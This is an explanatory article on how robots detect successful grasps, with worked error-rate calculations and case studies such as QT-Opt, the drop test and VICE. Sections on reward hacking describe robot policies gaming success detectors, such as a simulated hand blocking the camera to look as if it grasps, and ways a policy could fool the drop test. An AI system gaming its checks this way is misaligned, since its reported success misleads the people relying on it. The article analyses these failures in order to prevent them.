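# Success Detection in Robotic Grasping: Occlusion, Unseen Objects and Reward Hacking

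## What a success signal is and what robots use it for

Success detection in robotic grasping means deciding from sensor data whether a robot that tried to pick something up succeeded. A person standing beside the robot can usually tell at a glance, but a robot that makes thousands of attempts with nobody watching needs a procedure, called a success detector. The detector may be a rule about how far the gripper closed, a comparison of two photographs, a neural network trained on labelled images, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), or a person scoring video afterwards. Its output, the success signal, is often a yes or no and sometimes a score. Robots learn from this signal and act on it, and researchers use it to grade robots, so a detector's errors usually affect a robot's learning, its actions or its measured performance.

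### One attempt, from approach to lift

*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which seven robot arms with two-finger grippers made about 580,000 attempts to grasp objects from mixed bins over some 800 robot hours. Each arm had one colour camera with an over-the-shoulder view. At every step, the control program received the camera image, the gripper's height and whether the gripper was open or closed. It then chose to move the gripper slightly, turn it, open or close it, or end the attempt.

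As a robot arm reaches into a bin, the gripper may hide the object from the camera, a problem called occlusion. The robot senses the fingers closing through proprioception (its sensing of its own joints, gripper opening and motor effort), but this is only evidence of a grasp. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, use the example of a mug to explain that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure hold, and that a robot's record of the task should distinguish attempted grasps from confirmed ones. Images show an object's shape but not its weight or friction, and a cup that is slipping can look much like one held firmly.

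Lifting gives better evidence, since a badly held object tends to fall on the way up. However, an object can still fall after the grasp appears to have succeeded. One of the QT-Opt test objects was a soft toy octopus. The arm lifted it by the legs, the camera image showed a toy in the gripper, and the program ended the attempt. As the arm rose further, the octopus slid out, and the system recorded a failure. Whether an object is held depends on contact forces over time. The QT-Opt arms had a camera and joint position sensors, neither of which measures those forces, so the system had to infer from partial evidence whether the object was held.

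A success detector also needs a rule for what counts as success, because it can identify the state of the scene correctly and still give the wrong answer if the rule is wrong. QT-Opt required an object to be in the gripper above a certain height at the end of the attempt. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), the detector counts an object as picked up if it touches the gripper and does not touch the table. A mug held one centimetre above the table passes this test but fails QT-Opt's. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about a coffee pot, and cites an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was absent from the instruction or contradicted it.

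### Policies, episodes and rewards

An attempt of this kind, from the first movement to the final judgement, is an episode. The program that chooses the robot's actions from what it senses, nowadays usually a neural network, is the policy. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so as to increase a number, the reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard formulation. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

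r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

QT-Opt gave a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the detector counted it as a success and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 per step to encourage quick grasps. Without the penalty and discounting, a policy's expected reward would be the probability that the detector reports success. Training raises that probability, but its effect on the rate of real grasps depends on how accurately the detector identifies them.

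A success detector can make two kinds of error. A false success (a false positive, in statistics) is a failed attempt that the detector counts as a success. A missed success (a false negative) is a successful attempt that it counts as a failure.

### What each error costs

Researchers use the success signal to reward the robot during training, to decide when to end an episode, to filter training data and to measure the performance they report. The same error in the signal causes different problems in each use.

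In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) tested the effects of false successes and missed successes in the training reward separately, on an arm learning to reach a point in space. They flipped a share of the correct rewards at random, turning failures into successes in some runs and successes into failures in others. The arm still learned the task when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as false successes became more common. They argue that a false success draws the policy back towards a state that does not accomplish the task, whereas after a missed success the policy can still earn reward in another state that does. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), an agent whose extra reward included false successes scored worse than one that received no extra reward.

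QT-Opt's results are at least consistent with this. Kalashnikov and colleagues rechecked 28 recorded failures of their best policy and found that 3 were good grasps the detector had missed. Training had still produced a policy with a 96% success rate. They rechecked only recorded failures, so the check doesn't show how many recorded successes were false.

A more accurate success signal generally trains a better policy. Many recent systems take their reward from a reward model, a learned model that scores an episode or a moment in it. In three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the performance of the policy trained with it. They also found that policies trained faster with a learned progress score than with a learned yes-or-no judgement, which is one reason recent reward models grade partial progress.

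A detector can also decide when the robot should stop. Hu and colleagues studied systems in which a vision-language model issues short commands, a lower-level policy carries them out, and a success detector decides when to request the next command. They deliberately corrupted the detector's answers at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10%, performance did not suffer. At higher rates, false successes hurt performance badly, probably because the system moved on before the robot had completed the current command. Missed successes did only moderate harm, but each check in this set-up erred independently, so another check soon afterwards usually corrected the mistake. A real detector looking at an unchanged scene is likely to repeat its mistake, and the robot may then keep working at a finished task for a long time.

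Even an imperfect detector can make a robot more likely to finish a task. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) measured an accuracy of 0.93 for a vision-language model that judged 90 moments from three kinds of robot. If a task has five steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, without checking. With that detector and up to five retries per step, the calculated probability is 0.91. When the detector wrongly reports success, the robot misses a retry it needed or ends an action too early.

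When the same detector gives the reward and ends the episode, a false success both rewards a failed attempt and cuts it short. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm this way with their own reward model and with another. The other model often gave its top score when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended episodes early and reinforced the mistake. The policy trained with it reached 55% success, compared with 85% for the policy trained with their own model.

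Filtering matters for imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded episodes, because a failure wrongly marked as a success becomes an example to follow. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated two tasks for a two-armed robot and compared the robot's own success flag, computed from proprioception, with the true state of the simulator. Of 500 flagged successes per task, 238 were false when the robot passed a cube from one arm to the other, and 159 were false when it inserted a peg. Bedi disturbed the scenes to produce failures and used a deliberately simple flag, so these shares don't estimate the rate in real collections, but they show that a weak check can leave many failures in the training data.

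A missed success does less harm in filtering, where it normally means losing one episode, so a strict test is attractive. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a vision-language model asked for a plain yes or no accepted too many failures, and that accepting an episode only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false successes. But a strict test skews the data if it misses some kinds of success more often than others. Kalashnikov and colleagues suspected that their image test overlooked small objects, and a collection filtered by such a test would contain too few of them.

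The remaining use is reporting. Evaluation on real robots has conventionally required a person to be present throughout to reset the scene and score each trial. *AutoEval* (2025) replaces the scorer with a trained classifier. In a reported success rate, missed successes and wrongly accepted failures partly cancel. *GroundedDream* (2026), which trains policies on imagined episodes generated by a learned model of the world, tested its success classifier on 500 episodes with known outcomes. The classifier missed 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures, so it reported a success rate of 58.4% when the true rate was 55.2%. It misjudged 32 episodes, but the net error was only 16, so a reported rate can look more reliable than the individual labels behind it.

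### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Three fractions describe the errors of a yes-or-no detector. The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the detector reports as successes. The false positive rate is the share of real failures that it reports as successes. Precision is the share of reported successes that are real. For the *GroundedDream* classifier, the true positive rate is 268/276 (97%), the false positive rate is 24/224 (about 11%), and precision is 268/292 (about 92%).

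Precision depends on the policy as well as the detector. Suppose that 20% of a robot's attempts succeed, and that the detector catches 95% of successes but also passes 5% of failures. Real successes that it reports make up 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 of all attempts, and false ones make up 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Precision is

0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 83%.

When the same detector scores a policy early in training that succeeds 2% of the time, true positives make up 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 of all attempts and false positives make up 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049. Precision drops to 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28%, so nearly three in four of the rewards this policy receives are for failures.

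| True success rate | Reported success rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.8% | 28% |
| 20% | 23% | 83% |
| 80% | 77% | 99% |

With these error rates, the detector overstates the success rate of weak policies and slightly understates that of strong ones; it is correct at a true rate of 50%. A researcher who knows the detector's true positive rate t and false positive rate f can calculate the true success rate p. The detector reports successes at the rate r = f + (t − f)p, so p = (r − f) / (t − f). For the weakest policy in the table, p = (0.068 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.02. The correction works only if t and f are the same for this policy as for the episodes on which the researcher measured them.

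Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as success. *VLAW* used 0.8. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not change with the policy's success rate, which is convenient but hides the problem in the table. However, it depends on the kinds of failure in the test set. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.850 for a reward model on a drawer-opening task, but only 0.539 when the failures were episodes where the robot opened the wrong drawer.

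### Noise and reward hacking

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that earns high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. In a well-known case from 2017, a simulated hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The term does not imply any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behaviour increases reward.

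Whether a detector's errors open such a route depends more on their pattern than on their number. If the errors are pure noise, every failure has the same chance of passing as a success, say 5%. The expected reward is then f + (t − f)p, which can rise only if p rises, because t and f are fixed. Such noise still does damage, as the runs of Lin and colleagues showed, probably because false rewards outnumber real ones early on, when the policy is weak and precision is 28%. But in principle the noise averages out over more attempts, and the policy with the highest reward is still the one that grasps best.

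Suppose instead that the same 5% comes entirely from failures in which the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object. One failure in ten ends this way, and the detector passes half of those and none of the others. On the original episodes, the two detectors have the same false positive rate. But a policy that succeeds in 2% of attempts can now raise its reward by blocking the view more often, without grasping anything more. If training turned all its failures into this kind, the detector would report success in 0.019 + 0.98 × 0.5, or 51%, of attempts, while the true rate stayed at 2%. More training makes this error worse, and the correction formula fails because f, the false positive rate, has changed.

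*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured a milder version of this problem in simulated manipulation tasks. A classifier labelled a policy's episodes, the policy trained further on those labelled successful, and the cycle repeated. In one round, the classifier accepted a third of the policy's failures (65 of 196), including failed placements that looked like successes. That round was unusually bad. Only 5 of 90 rounds had a reported gain where an independent evaluation found a loss, and the policies ended up better than they had started. The classifier also learned from its own labels over the rounds, so part of the error may have come from changes in the classifier rather than the policy.

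## Detecting a grasp with gripper sensors and before-and-after images

The simplest success detectors involve no learning. After an attempt, the robot takes a reading, such as the gap between its fingers or the air pressure behind a suction cup, and compares it with a threshold an engineer chose in advance. These tests are fast and need little computation, and engineers can usually predict when they will fail. Nearly all of them have trouble detecting objects that change the reading by less than the threshold or the sensor's own error, because the result is the same as if the robot had grasped nothing. These are thin objects for a finger gap, light ones for a scale, and small ones for a camera.

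### Finger opening

When a two-finger gripper closes on nothing, its fingers meet. If an object is between them, they stop before they meet, and the gripper's position sensor measures the gap. This test needs no extra hardware, and researchers still use it. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Grasping Arbitrary Objects On-the-Move* (2024), a robot learned to grasp while moving at 10 to 20 centimetres per second and counted an attempt as a success whenever the gripper had not fully closed.

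An engineer who knows the object's width can use a narrower test. The grasp command in Franka Robotics' *Gripper*, the documentation for the company's robot hand, takes an expected width and two tolerances, each 5 mm by default. Franka Robotics gives the condition for success as

w − ε₁ < d < w + ε₂

where d is the measured distance between the fingers, w is the expected width, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the inner and outer tolerances. For a 40 mm block, the default test accepts any gap between 35 and 45 mm, so it rejects most wrong objects as well as an empty gripper. For a key 3 mm thick, the accepted range runs from −2 to 8 mm. That includes zero, so by this formula a fully closed, empty gripper passes. The user can shrink the inner tolerance, but only as far as the gripper can measure.

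Some grippers can't measure the gap between their fingers precisely enough to confirm a grasp. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (2020) describes a contest robot that sorted small, shiny parts such as screws and nuts. With its general-purpose gripper, the robot lifted the part out of the bin, tried to close the fingers again, and checked whether something still kept them from closing fully. The second closing is useful because a part can drop out during the lift and leave the fingers apart. The team's more delicate gripper had flexible materials and loose 3D-printing tolerances, so its gap reading was too imprecise for this check. Instead, the robot held the gripper tip in front of a red table tennis racket while a camera measured the average redness of a small patch of the image. This worked for known parts under known lighting, though the team remarked that a precisely made gripper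 would have made it unnecessary.

A gap between the fingers also doesn't show what is keeping them apart, which could be the edge of the bin, a fold of packaging or two objects at once. This matters when the robot has to fetch a particular object. In *Grasp2Vec* (2018), checking whether the gripper had fully closed could establish that the robot was holding something, but the reward had to come from comparing the requested object with the one the robot had picked up.

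### Motor force and current

Many industrial grippers have built-in object detection. Robotiq's *Control* (2019) describes grippers in which the user's force setting fixes a maximum motor current. When the fingers meet resistance and the current exceeds that maximum, the fingers stop and the gripper signals that it has detected an object. These grippers have no touch sensor. A Robotiq note updated in November 2025 explains that detection means only that the fingers failed to reach the position the program requested. If the program tells the gripper to close halfway and the object is exactly that wide, the fingers reach that position without resistance and the gripper signals nothing. Robotiq advises requesting a position well beyond the object's expected width.

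Thin objects are again a problem. Robotiq warns that a fingertip grasp of a thin object may succeed without triggering detection, and suggests that in such applications the program can proceed once the fingers have reached the requested position. The software company Intrinsic documents the same workaround for very thin objects. This avoids missed successes, but an empty gripper also reaches the requested position, so the workaround accepts empty grasps too. That may do little harm on a production line where the part is always in the same place, but it would make the check useless as a training reward, because a policy could collect the reward by closing an empty gripper.

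The same signal can also show that the gripper has later dropped the object, at least for thicker objects. A Robotiq gripper tries to keep closing if the object slips. If it signals contact and the fingers then reach the requested position, the program can treat the object as lost. For ordinary use, Robotiq recommends checking both finger position and object detection, because together they are more reliable than either alone.

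Force readings made some of the first large self-labelled grasping datasets possible. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a two-armed Baxter robot make about 50,000 grasp attempts over 700 hours on a cluttered table. In the first stage, the robot picked a random point near an object and a random gripper angle, closed the gripper and lifted whatever was in it by 20 cm. The program then labelled the attempt using the gripper's force sensor.

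Only 3,245 of Pinto and Gupta's 40,287 random grasp attempts succeeded, or about 8%. At that rate, a detector that caught 95% of successes and mislabeled 5% of failures as successes would have a precision of about 62%, though their force sensor may well have done better. Thin objects hardly affected detection because the gripper could not close to less than 37 mm and so could not hold them.

Other researchers made labelling easier by their choice of object. In *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019), a force sensor inside the gripper labelled 23,000 attempts in 60 hours. The training objects were wooden cylinders 1.5 cm across, whose rigidity and size give a clear force reading.

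Gripper sensors can miss light or thin household objects. *World Robot Challenge 2020 -- Partner Robot* (2022) describes a tidying robot that could confirm most grasps from its gripper angle and a force sensor in its wrist. Pens and keys were too light for this to work reliably, and the robot could not detect a spoon from either reading. The team built a touch sensor from a soft gel with markers inside and a small camera that tracked how the markers moved. It could detect a card about 1 mm thick, but a sheet of paper, at about 0.1 mm, barely moved the markers.

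### Suction pressure

A suction gripper gives a fairly direct signal of a grasp, because the pressure in the tube drops when the cup seals against an object and air can no longer flow in. The robot in *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* counted a pick as successful if the pressure fell below −55 kPa. *Description of Functions*, part of the manual for an industrial vacuum ejector (a device that creates suction), describes a similar "part present" signal that switches on when the vacuum reaches a set level. If the vacuum later falls below 20 mbar, the ejector signals that the robot has put the part down. A part that fell off on the way could presumably cause the same drop in vacuum, so the controller must also check whether it had ordered a release.

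The vacuum test works only on objects that can hold a seal. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017), in *Cartman*, describe a warehouse robot with a pressure switch on its vacuum line that detected both seals and dropped items. The robot also had a two-finger gripper for items that a suction cup cannot seal against, such as gloves and marbles. The test can also give a false positive when the cup seals against the floor of the bin, because the vacuum is good even though the robot has not picked up an object.

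In fruit picking, a seal also doesn't guarantee success, because a cup can hold an apple that is still attached to the tree. *An analysis of sensor selection for fruit picking with suction-based grippers* (Krueger, Rosette and Davidson, 2026) reports 83 picks recorded in a commercial orchard in Washington State. Every trial started after the cup had sealed on the fruit, so a pressure test at that moment would have passed all 83, including the 11 that failed.

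The gripper had sensors for vacuum pressure, cup bending and distance to the fruit, and the arm had a force sensor. Krueger and colleagues trained two small classifiers on all four types of reading to recognise whether the robot was still pulling, was about to lose the apple, had picked it or had failed. They then shuffled one sensor's readings at a time to measure how much each sensor contributed. Force was the best evidence of a completed pick, because when the stem breaks, the gripper takes the whole load of the fruit and the force changes and stays changed. Force alone did poorly at warning of a slip, for which the bending and pressure readings were more useful. The better classifier was right 91.3% of the time, but the test set was only a tenth of the trials and so contained very few failed picks.

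### Weight

A scale under the container measures the weight removed from it. Unlike finger-gap or vacuum readings, this measurement can also help identify the object if the robot knows what each object weighs. Several teams relied on this at the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, where robots moved mixed products between containers.

After its robot grasped wrongly identified items in 2016, the NimbRo team added a weight check for 2017. According to *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018), the robot lifted an item and compared the change in weight with the expected weight. If the two differed by less than 5 g or 10% of the item's weight, the robot kept the item. Otherwise it dropped the item and counted a failure. The check also guarded against lifting two items at once. It is again weakest for very light items. If the expected item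 weighs 4 g and the gripper comes up empty, the measured change of 0 g is within 5 g of the expected weight, so the grasp passes the check.

In the contest, missed successes did more damage. A robot that acts on the signal immediately can let go of an item it has successfully grasped. Because of operators' mistakes, the robot had the wrong item weights for one task and discarded nearly everything it grasped. In the final, it grasped a cup made of thin wire, one of the hardest items, but then dropped it because of an imprecise weight reading. The team finished second and thought the scales might have kept them from first place.

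Morrison and colleagues, whose robot won, used weight to check the identification the camera made before each grasp. If the measured weight did not match the identified item but matched just one other item in the container, the program changed the identification and carried on. If it matched several others, the robot showed the item to a second camera. In a 7.2-hour test, 241 of 863 grasp attempts failed, and the robot recovered from all but 10 of those failures without help. In those 10 cases, the weight was misleading because the robot had taken a wrong item that weighed the same as the right one, lifted two items whose combined weight matched a third, or dropped an item outside the work area, which makes the container lighter just as a successful pick does.

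### The drop test

A robot learning to grasp from a bin of assorted objects usually has no expected width or weight to compare its sensor readings with. For *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) needed labels for over 800,000 grasp attempts, which 6 to 14 robot arms made over two months. People switched the system on and changed the objects in the bins, but did not label the attempts.

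They first checked the gap between the fingers, counting an attempt as a success if the gripper's position reading was above 1 cm. This worked well for large objects but often missed thin ones. The reading depends on the object's thickness where the fingers hold it, so a pen or a thin pad of paper gives less than 1 cm however firmly the robot holds it. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, but the fingers were flexible and wore down unevenly over the two months, so the reading from an empty gripper probably varied too much between robots for a threshold close to zero.

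Levine and colleagues therefore added a second check, the drop test:

1. The gripper closes, and the arm rises above the bin until the camera can no longer see it.
2. The camera takes a picture of the bin.
3. The gripper opens and drops anything it was holding back into the bin.
4. The camera takes a second picture.
5. A program subtracts one picture from the other.

If the gripper was empty, the bin has not changed and the two pictures are usually identical. If it held something, the object is missing from the first picture and present in the second. The program only has to detect a change in a bin that is in plain view, so it does not need to recognise the object, judge the grip or see past the fingers. It compares images taken by the same camera a short time apart, which suits a collection of robots whose cameras, lighting and bins all differed slightly.

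The image comparison also needs a threshold, which must be high enough to exclude camera noise and low enough to detect the smallest object in the bin. There may be no value that does both. An object the same colour as the bin, or one that lands partly behind another, changes the picture less than its size would suggest. False successes can come from anything else that changes between the two pictures, such as a shadow, an object still rolling, or a pile that settles late.

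Two years later, Kalashnikov and colleagues used the drop test as the reward for QT-Opt. They first trained a policy on the 580,000 recorded attempts, reaching a success rate of 87%, and then trained it further on another 28,000 attempts of its own. In the final test, seven robots each made 102 attempts on objects that had not appeared in training, and 96% of the attempts succeeded. Irpan and Pastor (2018), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, compare this with 78% for the earlier method of Levine and colleagues.

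The 3 good grasps among the 28 recorded failures make little difference to that result. If all 28 came from these 714 attempts, as seems likely from the percentages, correcting the labels raises the success rate from 96.1% to 96.5%. The suspected bias against small objects could matter more, because the policy would have received less reward for picking them up during training.

### What it would take to fool the drop test

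A QT-Opt policy controlled the gripper's movements only until the end of the attempt. A fixed routine then moved the arm out of the camera's view, took a picture, opened the gripper and took a second picture. To earn a reward without lifting anything, the policy would have had to leave the bin in a state that kept changing by itself, for example by setting a ball rolling or leaning one object against another so that it toppled between the two pictures.

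Such tricks are possible in principle, but hard to learn. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the policy has produced it by chance, and this one would be rewarded only when the movement happened to fall within a short interval that the policy did not control. A real grasp is rewarded nearly every time, so once a policy can grasp, grasping is the easier way to earn the reward. The risk of learning such a trick is greater early in training, when real successes are rare.

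A detector that uses a live camera view gives the policy much more influence over the result, because the gripper is in the picture and the policy controls its position. If a certain position makes an empty gripper look full, the policy can move the gripper there and hold it still until the detector has classified the grasp. This works every time and doesn't depend on lucky timing. The drop test prevents it by removing the gripper from the picture and treating the object's fall as evidence that the robot had held it.

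Keeping the decision to stop separate from the reward also helps. Kalashnikov and colleagues tried a scripted rule that ended an attempt when the gripper was closed, above a certain height and still moving up. An empty gripper can meet all three conditions, but meeting them only ended the attempt, and the reward still depended on the drop test.

If the goal is to grasp any object, the drop test doesn't stop a policy from scoring well by choosing the easy ones. Kalashnikov and colleagues found that their robots did try a variety of objects, but the choice still affected the score. The 96% score came from trials in which objects were returned to the bin, so easier ones were always available. When the researchers stopped returning objects, success was 88% over the first 20 attempts and 76% over all 30, because the last few objects were usually very small and often stuck in a corner.

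The test also takes time and is unsuitable for fragile objects. More importantly, it only works for tasks that can end with the robot letting go. A robot that has just handed over an object or inserted a peg cannot drop it to check whether it succeeded. Robots doing such tasks usually detect success from their own joint readings or from a camera, often with a trained image classifier.

### How much joint data can reveal

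Bedi measured what each of these two sources can contribute after a robot has wrongly declared success. In his simulations, each task had 500 flagged successes, of which 47.6% were false in the cube transfer and 31.8% in the peg insertion.

Bedi trained two detectors to find these false successes. One used only proprioception, summarized as 39 statistics about how fast the arms' 12 joints had moved. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in pixels, taken from a camera image of the final scene. He tested both on 150 held-out episodes per task.

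| Task | Detector | False successes found | True successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Vision | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Vision | 94% | 99% |

Both columns matter to someone cleaning a training set. If these rates held for all 500 peg episodes, the joint-data detector would leave about 56 false successes in the set and throw away about 63 real ones. The vision detector would leave about 10 and throw away 3 or 4. Cleaning would raise the share of real successes from 68% to about 83% with joint data and 97% with vision.

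Bedi regards the joint-data figures as upper bounds, mainly because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of the cube task, the average speed feature was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference of 0.001 separated the two groups fairly well only because the values within each group hardly varied. Bedi's measure of the separation, Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups), was about 1. If a real sensor added noise with a spread of 0.01 to that feature, d would fall to about 0.1, and the groups would overlap almost completely.

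Bedi's other reasons concern the tasks. In the cube transfer, he argues, a failure changes the load on the arm, which makes it an ordinary execution failure that a loose success check missed. Joint data would be much less useful for a failure that left the arm's movement unchanged. In the peg task, the scripted controller had the peg's true position and steered the arm towards it. When Bedi moved the peg, the arm took a slightly different path, which was correlated with the outcome. A learned policy without access to the true position would move differently, and the correlation might be weaker or absent.

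The signal was also present in every part of the episode, including the first 100 steps, which is another reason for caution. A difference that early in the cube task probably has more to do with where the cube started than with the load on the arm after a failure. In that case, the detector was partly predicting which starting positions would lead to failure, and this could stop working with a different controller or object arrangement.

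The vision figures are likely to be optimistic too, because the program found the object by its colour in a simulated image without the clutter or changing light of a real workspace. The study also covers only two tasks and one random seed. For peg insertion, the 65% and 94% correspond to 31 and 45 of 48 false successes. That gap is large enough to be convincing for this simulation, but the exact percentages would probably change with another set of episodes.

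## Image classifiers trained to recognise one task's success

When a task rules out the drop test, a camera can often show whether the robot has succeeded. Engineers usually turn the camera image into a success signal by training a neural network on images that a person has labelled as successes or failures. They no longer need a rule about finger gaps or weights, but the classifier depends heavily on which images it was trained on.

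### From labelled images to a reward

The network converts an image into a score p between 0 and 1. Each training image has a label y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all training images of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a success, only the first term counts. The loss is 0.11 for a score of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a failure, the second term penalises high scores in the same way. During reinforcement learning, a program compares the score of each new image with a threshold and gives a reward of 1 if the score is higher and 0 otherwise.

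Suppose that a classifier gives five successes the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.87 and 0.62, and five failures the scores 0.89, 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.03. Raising the threshold trades false successes for missed ones:

| Threshold | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because one failure scores higher than two of the successes. False successes usually do more harm than false failures when the classifier is used as a reward, so a threshold well above 0.5 makes sense.

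In *PAKT*, Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) used such classifiers to train a robot arm on four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer's mainboard. The gripper already held the part at the start of each episode, so the classifiers judged insertions rather than grasps, but the same method works for either. Success looks different in each task, so they trained a separate classifier for each, using images from cameras on the robot's wrist. Each classifier was built on ResNet-10, a small image network that had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection. They kept this network's weights fixed and trained only a few small layers on top. Because they had only a few thousand labelled images, this probably reduced the risk that the classifier would memorise them.

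To collect the images, a person steered the robot through the task and held down a button while the part was correctly in place. Frames recorded with the button down were labelled successes and all others failures, giving about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. The person deliberately included failures that looked like successes, such as a part that was halfway in, crooked or touching the wrong slot. Johannsmeier and Narang set the classifier's threshold at 0.85 and kept the classifier fixed during reinforcement learning.

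The chance that an image with a given score shows a real success depends on how often the policy succeeds. A third of the training images were successes, but early in reinforcement learning the share may be closer to 1%. At that rate, an image that scores 0.85 would have only about a 10% chance of being a real success, and one that scores 0.99 about 67%, even if the scores were accurate probabilities for the training images.

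A small error rate per image can also become a large one per episode, because the classifier scores many images in each episode. In PAKT it scored ten images per second, and an episode could last 150 steps or more. If every image of a failed attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of passing, 14% of failed attempts lasting 150 steps would earn a reward. Neighbouring images look alike, so real errors come in clusters and the share would be lower.

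### Collecting labels and correcting mistakes

PAKT's method for building classifiers comes from an earlier system, HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*). A person steers the robot with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed and turned in any direction, and clicks its button when the task is complete. About ten runs of ten seconds each typically give 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, which take about five minutes to collect.

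If the classifier makes mistakes, the person records more images of the kind it gets wrong. For example, if it accepts a memory module that is resting on its slot but hasn't been pushed in, the person can hold the module in that position, vary the angle a little, and add the images to the training set as failures. If it misses successes, the person adds more images of success. This works for mistakes that the person notices or can foresee.

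The HIL-SERL classifiers were between 95% and 99% accurate. In the task closest to ordinary grasping, the robot had to pick up a loose USB connector, plug it in and let go. The policy for this task used two wrist cameras and a side camera, but the classifier used only the side camera and was 96% accurate.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a classifier makes. If the test images had the typical mix of 200 successes and 1,000 failures, 96% accuracy would mean 48 errors. The classifier could make all 48 by missing 24% of the successes or by accepting 4.8% of the failures. On the same mix, a classifier that rejected every image would be 83% accurate.

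Even so, every HIL-SERL policy reached a 100% success rate in the final tests, most after one to two and a half hours of training. Training started from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person watched the robot and took over when it went wrong. This probably helped the classifiers by keeping the policy close to situations that their training images covered. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, a person scored every episode instead of a classifier.

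### Why fixed examples are not enough

Cross-entropy training controls the classifier's scores only for images like those in the training set. Suppose every success in the set shows closed fingers holding a block in the air, and every failure shows an open gripper. The classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by looking for either the block or closed fingers. If it relies on closed fingers, it will still do well on test images of the same two kinds. But if a policy closes the gripper on nothing and lifts it, the classifier will accept the resulting image, which is unlike any in the training set.

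Even a few such images matter, because training makes the policy repeat whatever earned a reward. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) argue that a fixed classifier can avoid this only if its training examples of failure cover every situation the robot could reach.

A real robot arm trained with a fixed classifier failed all ten test trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. Classifier exploitation may not explain all of these failures, because a policy also learns little from a score that stays near zero until the task is complete.

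### Using the policy's own states as failures

One remedy is to keep collecting failures from the policy while it trains. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, introduced a method of this kind, known as VICE:

1. A person supplies examples of successful outcomes, but no failures.
2. The robot runs its current policy and records the states it reaches.
3. The program trains the classifier to separate the person's examples, labelled 1, from the policy's states, labelled 0.
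4. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, using a reward based on the classifier's score.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new policy.

If the policy produces an image that the classifier mistakes for a success, it starts to produce many more like it. These all enter the next round of classifier training as failures, so their scores fall and the policy is no longer rewarded for producing them.

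Real successes also enter as failures, but in theory they keep a higher score. Take a plain classifier trained on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. If a situation makes up a share e of the examples and a share q of the policy's states, its ideal score is

e / (e + q)

A situation that fools the classifier but never appears among the examples has e = 0, so its score falls to 0. A real success gets a score close to 1 if the policy rarely reaches it. Once the policy produces the same mix of successes as the examples, e equals q and every success scores 0.5.

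VICE's own classifier also takes into account how likely the policy was to choose its action:

D(s, a) = f(s, a) / (f(s, a) + π(a|s))

Here s is the state, a is the action, f is the part the network learns, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log f − log π. The second term rewards less likely actions, which keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

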